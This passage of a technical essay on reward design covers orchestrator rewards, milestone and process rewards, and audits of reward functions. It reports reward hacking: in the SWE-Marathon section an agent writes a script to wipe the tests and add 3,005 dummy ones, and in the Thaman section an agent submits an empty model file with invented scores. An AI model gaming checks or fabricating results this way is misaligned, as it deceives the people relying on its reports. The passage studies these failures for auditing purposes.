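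- task: 1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0;
- format: the share of rounds in which its output follows the required template;
- diversity: half a point if it makes enough calls per round on average, and half a point if it uses enough different tools;
- efficiency: 1 if the length of the text and the cost of the calls stay within their targets, falling to 0 when both reach twice the target.

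Kimi's orchestrator could keep raising its reward by adding subagents, at least up to the maximum in the example above. ParaManager gains nothing from further calls once it passes the threshold, and too many calls reduce its efficiency score, so large-scale padding doesn't increase its reward.

Small-scale padding can earn as much reward as a correct answer. Suppose the thresholds are two calls per round and three different tools. An orchestrator that solves an easy problem with one call, within budget, scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. One that makes two calls per round, uses three tools and gives a wrong answer, also within budget, scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the correct solution were 50% over both targets, it would score 2.5, less than the wrong answer.

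This matters less late in training because the learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Once all the attempts meet the thresholds, the diversity term is the same for each and drops out of the comparison. Correctness then counts for more, but by then the orchestrator has settled into making two calls per round whether or not the problem needs them. The formula has no weights that fade to zero, so nothing in it removes the habit.

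Yuan and colleagues report that ParaManager was more accurate than fixed workflows and other strong orchestrators, and that it also worked well with larger models not used in its training. Higher accuracy is good evidence that the system as a whole works but does not show how many of the calls were necessary.

### Milestones for web agents

Developers also reward intermediate steps when a single agent has a long task. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. On the benchmark WebArena-Lite, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their attempts, often repeating the same unproductive actions.

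In response, the researchers had Gemini split each task into sub-goals as it worked, which raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points. They also developed MiRA, a training method that gives an agent extra reward for reaching milestones. For instance, an agent looking for the price of a customer's last order might earn some reward for opening the list of orders and some more for opening the right one. With MiRA, the success rate of the open model Gemma 3 12B rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier result for an open model was WebRL's 38.4%.

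The whole training method, including the reward for completing the task, produced the 36.6-point rise, so that figure overstates what the milestones contributed. The comparison with WebRL suggests a smaller advantage of 4.6 points, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues write that their use of milestones as auxiliary rewards guarantees that the milestones do not bias the agent against the final goal. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that they use a pragmatic form of shaping that drops the strict conditions of Ng and colleagues and therefore loses the guarantee. The good results show that the milestones helped on this benchmark, but they do not establish the guarantee.

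The milestones are explicit statements that a person can read and check, which is an advantage over a learned score with no stated meaning. But in training, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges whether the agent has reached each milestone, and a separate trained model judges the final result. An agent could learn to produce pages that Gemini wrongly counts as reaching a milestone, much as the NetHack agent satisfied a faulty test for the oracle.

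### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Reasoning in text also has intermediate steps that can be rewarded. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that scores a complete answer from a process reward model, which scores every step. The step scores give the learner more information, but someone has to decide how to combine them.

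The usual way to combine step scores is to add them, as in the ordinary return. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Its proposed method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum.

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem have three steps each:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
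| Eloquent plan, wrong calculation | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Plain and correct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The sum favours the wrong solution because two impressive steps make up for the error. The minimum favours the correct one.

The difference is larger when the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. With sums and no discounting, each step in the wrong solution receives its own score plus all later ones, which gives 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5. Ignoring the baseline that algorithms normally subtract, training makes the first two steps more likely and the third less likely, so the model learns to write plans and avoid calculating. With the minimum, every step through the worst one receives the lowest score, −0.5, and any later steps receive 0. All three steps become less likely, as they would if the model had been marked wrong.

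In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum in a way that needs only a small change to existing programs. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), so that low scores count for more, and then add the results. As T approaches 0, this sum approaches the minimum. At T = 1, the three steps receive about −0.04, −0.19 and −0.33, so the penalty is largest at the error.

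The researchers tried both methods on three versions of the language model Qwen2.5. Training collapsed near the beginning with sums, but with the minimum the models reached results comparable to training on checked final answers, in about 30% as many steps. *Stop Summation* also describes a real case of the problem in the example, in which a model learned to produce only thinking steps and never solve anything.

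The minimum did not eliminate hacking. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced it further and produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% over five maths benchmarks. The researchers also found hacking through answers with only one step and answers with none. They attribute the one-step answers partly to how the baseline was calculated, and changed the calculation. A minimum can also favour short answers by itself. If each step has a 10% chance of a bad score, a one-step answer avoids one 90% of the time and a ten-step answer only 35% of the time. The checked answers were not fully reliable either, because the checker accepted long, repetitive solutions that could make training collapse within five updates.

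*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise presents the minimum as a way to stop a few high-scoring steps from compensating for a wrong one. This suits mathematics, where one false step invalidates a proof, better than a search for 100 separate facts, where 99 correct facts are still useful.

Kimi's completion term is the share of subagents that finish their tasks, so, like a sum, it can stay high when an essential task fails. If 19 subagents complete trivial tasks and the one with the essential task fails, the share is still 95%, whereas a minimum would be 0. But if 20 subagents each finish 95% of the time, independently, all of them finish only 36% of the time, so a minimum would teach the orchestrator to create fewer subagents and could bring back serial collapse. The PURE experiments involved a single model solving maths problems, so they cannot show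 which effect would be stronger.

### How closely an orchestrator matches a manager

An orchestrator does the job of a classical manager. Its subagents see only their own part of the task, as Dayan and Hinton's workers do. The two arrangements differ in three important ways.

Unlike classical workers, Kimi's subagents receive no new reward while the orchestrator trains, so they cannot learn new exploits during that time. They still have the habits they learned in earlier training, and a delegation gap remains wherever those habits differ from what the orchestrator needs. Training only the orchestrator is the most common arrangement in Zhang's survey, but some systems also train the subagents, either on a shared result or with separate signals for each role. Systems with separate signals are closer to a feudal hierarchy and have more of its risks.

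Dietterich's manager could call only the subtasks that a programmer had defined, whereas an orchestrator can assign any sub-goal it can describe in a sentence. The orchestrator is therefore less likely to lack a good sub-goal, but it can also invent trivial ones, which a fixed set of subtasks would exclude.

Finally, an orchestrator has to combine the results of many workers running at once. Gao and colleagues found that models were generally worse at this than at dividing and assigning the work. Errors in combining results can make the final answer wrong even when every subagent completes a sensible subtask. Deciding when to stop is another weak point. Zhang found no method in the 84 works he collected that explicitly trains this decision. ParaManager can choose to end a task, and its efficiency term favours ending sooner, but no term rewards it for recognising when further work would not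 help.

These differences make it hard to trace a failure to the decision to delegate. An investigator can see from a log that an orchestrator created a subagent and that the task then failed, but not whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Dietterich could compare the doors of his maze by counting the moves through each one. Here, an investigator would have to rerun the task many times without the subagent, because a language model may act differently on each run.

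## Auditing rewards: driving and long software tasks

Designers can investigate a failure by rerunning the task without one subagent, but they can also look for faults in the reward itself. In a reward audit, someone checks whether a reward ranks behaviour as the designer would. They can do this before training by scoring imagined runs on paper, during training by scoring the half-trained agent's behaviour, or after training by examining the finished agent.

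### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight such checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the publications in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to calculate the return of a whole trip. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

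| Check | Example of a failure | Driving papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes, even to keep away from a pedestrian | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee that it was safe |
| Ranking that people would reject | A crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Frequent crashes score as well as not driving | 9 of 9 |
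| Loophole that an agent can learn | A racing car keeps to the centre of the track because the reward pays for it | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Missing outcome | Nothing for passenger comfort | – |
| Outcome counted twice | Collision and repair penalties both cover damage to the car | – |
| Tuning by trial and error | Changing the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
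| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor or the stopping rule | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every 10 metres of a 1-kilometre trip and subtracts 20 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, and staying parked earns 0. This reward ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, as did seven of the nine published rewards.

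Raising the penalty to 100 corrects that ranking, because the crash now earns −50. The third check is whether the reward also has a sensible attitude to risk. It uses the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

where G is the return of a trip. With returns of 100, −50 and 0, p is one third. A car that completed one trip in three and crashed halfway through the other two would be worth as much as a parked one, although it crashed once per kilometre. In this example, a designer who wanted at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of 10 million points.

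Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

A car trained with a huge crash penalty might learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better driving policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is a temporary aid to learning, separate from the reward that expresses what the designer wants.

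To look for loopholes, they suggest taking a run with some undesirable behaviour and editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original earns more than the edited version, the reward probably has a loophole. They suspect they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers because researchers had already removed them by trial and error. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and length of training its designers used.

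*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also describes some of the checks as impractical to do by hand, because nobody can think through every traffic situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. It suggests starting from software that generates dangerous scenarios automatically.

### The distance between two rewards

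The checks can expose a fault but do not measure how far a reward is from the right one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance for this purpose, called EPIC. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because potential-based shaping changes many of them without changing the best policy. EPIC therefore first converts each reward R into a standard form:

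C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. Suppose a designer adds the shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. The first term in the brackets then contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes Φ(s), which cancel the bonus. The remaining constants also cancel.

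The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

*STARC* (2023) explains that two rewards have a distance of 0 if they differ only by potential-based shaping and a positive scale factor. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.22, no correlation gives 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

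EPIC draws its random states independently, so it may have to evaluate the reward on impossible transitions, such as a car crossing a city in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data, which makes the EPIC distance unreliable.

The larger difficulty with using EPIC for an audit is that it needs a correct reward for comparison, which the designer is still trying to write. Researchers have such a reward when they test a reward-learning method on a task with a known reward.

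### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

A designer who can't write the correct reward may still be able to say which of two runs is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, based their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on such judgements. (A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.) A person compares pairs of runs, a program compares the same pairs by their returns, and

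coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where

- P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order;
- Q is the number they rank in opposite orders;
- X₀ is the number that tie only under the reward;
- Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's judgement.

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a car that can complete its trip for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This gamble therefore ranks above staying parked under the reward, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

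Despite that score, the one wrong pair means the car would accept a 10% risk of crashing. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so an auditor also needs to check which pairs disagree.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of rewards for an agent that looks for food and water on a small grid. They saw a ranking of 12 runs that was presented as an expert's, though the researchers had generated it from the task's own measure of success. Participants chose the reward that produced the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the two rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient.

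Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see the return of each run in the expert's comparisons, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

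The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people in the group, this means one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four rewards almost never did. People who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. On the landing task and two simulated robots, these models did at least as well as those trained with the usual method. An auditor of such a model would need new comparisons, because the model was fitted to the old ones.

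The number of comparisons an audit needs depends on the task. On the food-and-water grid, coefficients from 12 ranked runs closely matched those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used a realistic racing game, found that the coefficient reliably predicted people's later preferences only above a certain number of comparisons. Its main experiments collected at most 40 comparisons, so the coefficient probably helped little in them.

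The choice of runs also matters. If they all show similar behaviour, the coefficient can be high even though the reward is wrong about all other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using visibly different runs, such as those produced by agents partly trained on different rewards. Even a varied collection may leave out behaviour that no agent has learned yet.

### Stronger agents and sudden changes

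Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) illustrate that problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of varying strength on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards, then scored the agents on the true rewards. The agents controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers made an agent stronger by giving it a larger neural network, more training, finer control over its actions or more accurate observations.

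Stronger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues called these shifts in behaviour "phase transitions".

In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car from a side road onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the side road. Suppose ten cars average 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops instead and the other nine average 25, the average across all ten rises to 22.5, but the stopped car never arrives.

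An audit of the weaker agents could have missed this fault. If every sampled run included a successful merge, average speed and journey time might have ranked the runs in the same order, giving a coefficient of 1. The first run with a stopped car would have exposed the fault, but no such run existed until an agent could discover that behavior.

A high correlation between the proxy return and the true return does not rule out reward hacking. In most of the tasks, the two were strongly and positively correlated over 30 runs, even for agents that hacked the proxy. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start.

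Making agents stronger did not always do harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Stronger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points. In the insulin task, whether the reward was wrong depended on whose objective counted. Agents trained to reduce medical risk did so, but they used more insulin, so the patient paid more.

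Since the true reward may not be available in practice, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without it. They measured how much a new policy's choice of actions differed from that of a policy people had already judged acceptable. They tried three versions of this method on five sets of policies and checked how often each gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The best results were close to 90%, but each version fell below 60% on at least one set. On the pandemic task, one version reached 88% and another 45%.

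These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a known one, not how harmful it is, so a much better policy would also look unusual. Pan and colleagues add that an agent trained to avoid a detector's alarms might learn to evade it.

The networks were small by current standards, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often today's agents hack their rewards. It does show that a designer has to repeat the audit as the agent improves, using runs from the latest version, because reward hacking may increase suddenly. The audit also needs repeating when the tasks get harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 language models and found that those that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants.

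### Twenty long software tasks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited agents on 20 software projects that they estimated would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. One project is to rebuild Kubernetes, a large system for managing programs across many computers, in another programming language. A hidden set of tests, called the verifier, determines whether the result earns the reward.

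Before release, Desai and colleagues checked that a human-written solution passed each verifier and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also told other agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and found and fixed 12 exploits this way. These tests apply Knox and colleagues' ranking check to extreme cases, since an honest solution should score higher than an empty one or a fake.

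They then ran 13 combinations of language model and agent software five times on each project, for 1,300 attempts in all. With the help of a language model, they read the record of each attempt and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken some step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier, and 0.85 meant that it had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass.

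| | Attempts | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Some step towards an exploit | 179 of 1,300 (13.8%) | 15 of 20 |
| Deliberate bypass in the submitted work | 132 of 1,300 (10.2%) | 10 of 20 |
| Bypass that earned the reward | 0 | 0 |

The rate of submitted bypasses varied widely between models, from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7.

One agent decided that rebuilding Kubernetes was infeasible and tried to fake the test results instead. The verifier restored the original test files before running them, so the agent wrote a script that would start after the restoration, empty the files and add 3,005 dummy tests, enough to meet the project's minimum of 3,000 passing tests. The verifier's checks for altered tests and tools detected the attempt, and the agent received no reward.

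The audit found no successful exploits, but it could detect only those that left a trace. A bypass that passed the verifier and went unnoticed by the people and model reading the records would have counted as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. They were also auditing their own benchmark, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence.

### Auditing both levels of a hierarchy

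None of these studies audited a manager's reward and a worker's reward separately. The method below extrapolates from them to hierarchies, and its value in practice is unknown.

Take the two routes through the two-room maze, where the designer wants a short journey.

| | Lower door | Upper door | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's judgement | Worse | Better | Upper door first |
| Return in task reward | −8 | −5 | Upper door first |
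| Worker completes its sub-goal | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Worker reward | −2 | −3 | Lower door first |

Auditing the manager's reward alone would not reveal the fault. The task reward ranks the two routes in the same order as the designer, so the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this pair is 1. Completion rates would not reveal it either, because the worker leaves the room on both routes and would score 100%. A designer who checked only the ranking and the completion rate, as the filters for written rewards in L2HR do, could approve a robot that takes the longer route.

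The fault appears when the auditor compares the worker reward with the return for the whole journey. The two rank the routes in opposite orders, which gives a coefficient of −1. EPIC would not detect the fault, because it compares rewards for single transitions, and both rewards subtract 1 for every move in the left room. The rankings differ only because the worker's total leaves out every move after the door.

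An audit of both levels could therefore run as follows:

1. Collect complete runs of the task and have the designer compare them. Disagreement between the designer's ranking and the task reward reveals a design gap.
2. For each sub-goal, collect worker runs that start in the same state and end in different exit states.
3. Let the manager carry on from each exit state to the end of the task, and record the full return.
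4. Compare the ranking by worker reward with the ranking by full return. Disagreement reveals a delegation gap.

Only the first step needs human judgement. The others need a simulator or many repeated runs, which is expensive for a language-model orchestrator.

The runs in the second step cannot all come from the trained worker. In the maze, that worker always takes the lower door from this square, so the auditor could never learn from its runs that the upper door was better. The auditor has to add runs that take other routes, perhaps from earlier versions of the worker or from a script.

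A single coefficient for each sub-goal can hide serious faults, as it did for the car that risked a crash. Suppose the auditor compares ten pairs of routes and the rankings disagree on two. The coefficient is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 whether each disagreement adds 2 moves to the robot's route or traps it in an endless loop. Recording the lost return for each disagreement would distinguish the two cases.

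Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not affect their coefficient, but the proof covers runs that continue indefinitely from the same distribution of starting states. A worker stops at an exit, so shaping can still change how it ranks two exits. The auditor should use the worker's complete score, including any shaping.

Completion records may also be false. Some of Thaman's tasks form chains in which each step needs the results of the one before, and the most common exploit in these chains was to fabricate those results instead of doing the work. In a separate five-step task, an agent had to train a model and report its performance. The agent read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. The submission passed every automatic check, so an auditor who counted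 completed steps would have recorded a success. Only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

A change in the manager can make an earlier audit of the worker outdated, even if the worker and its reward stay the same. This is because the full return in the third step depends on what the manager does next. If the goal moved to the bottom of the right room, the worker reward that failed the audit would pass it.
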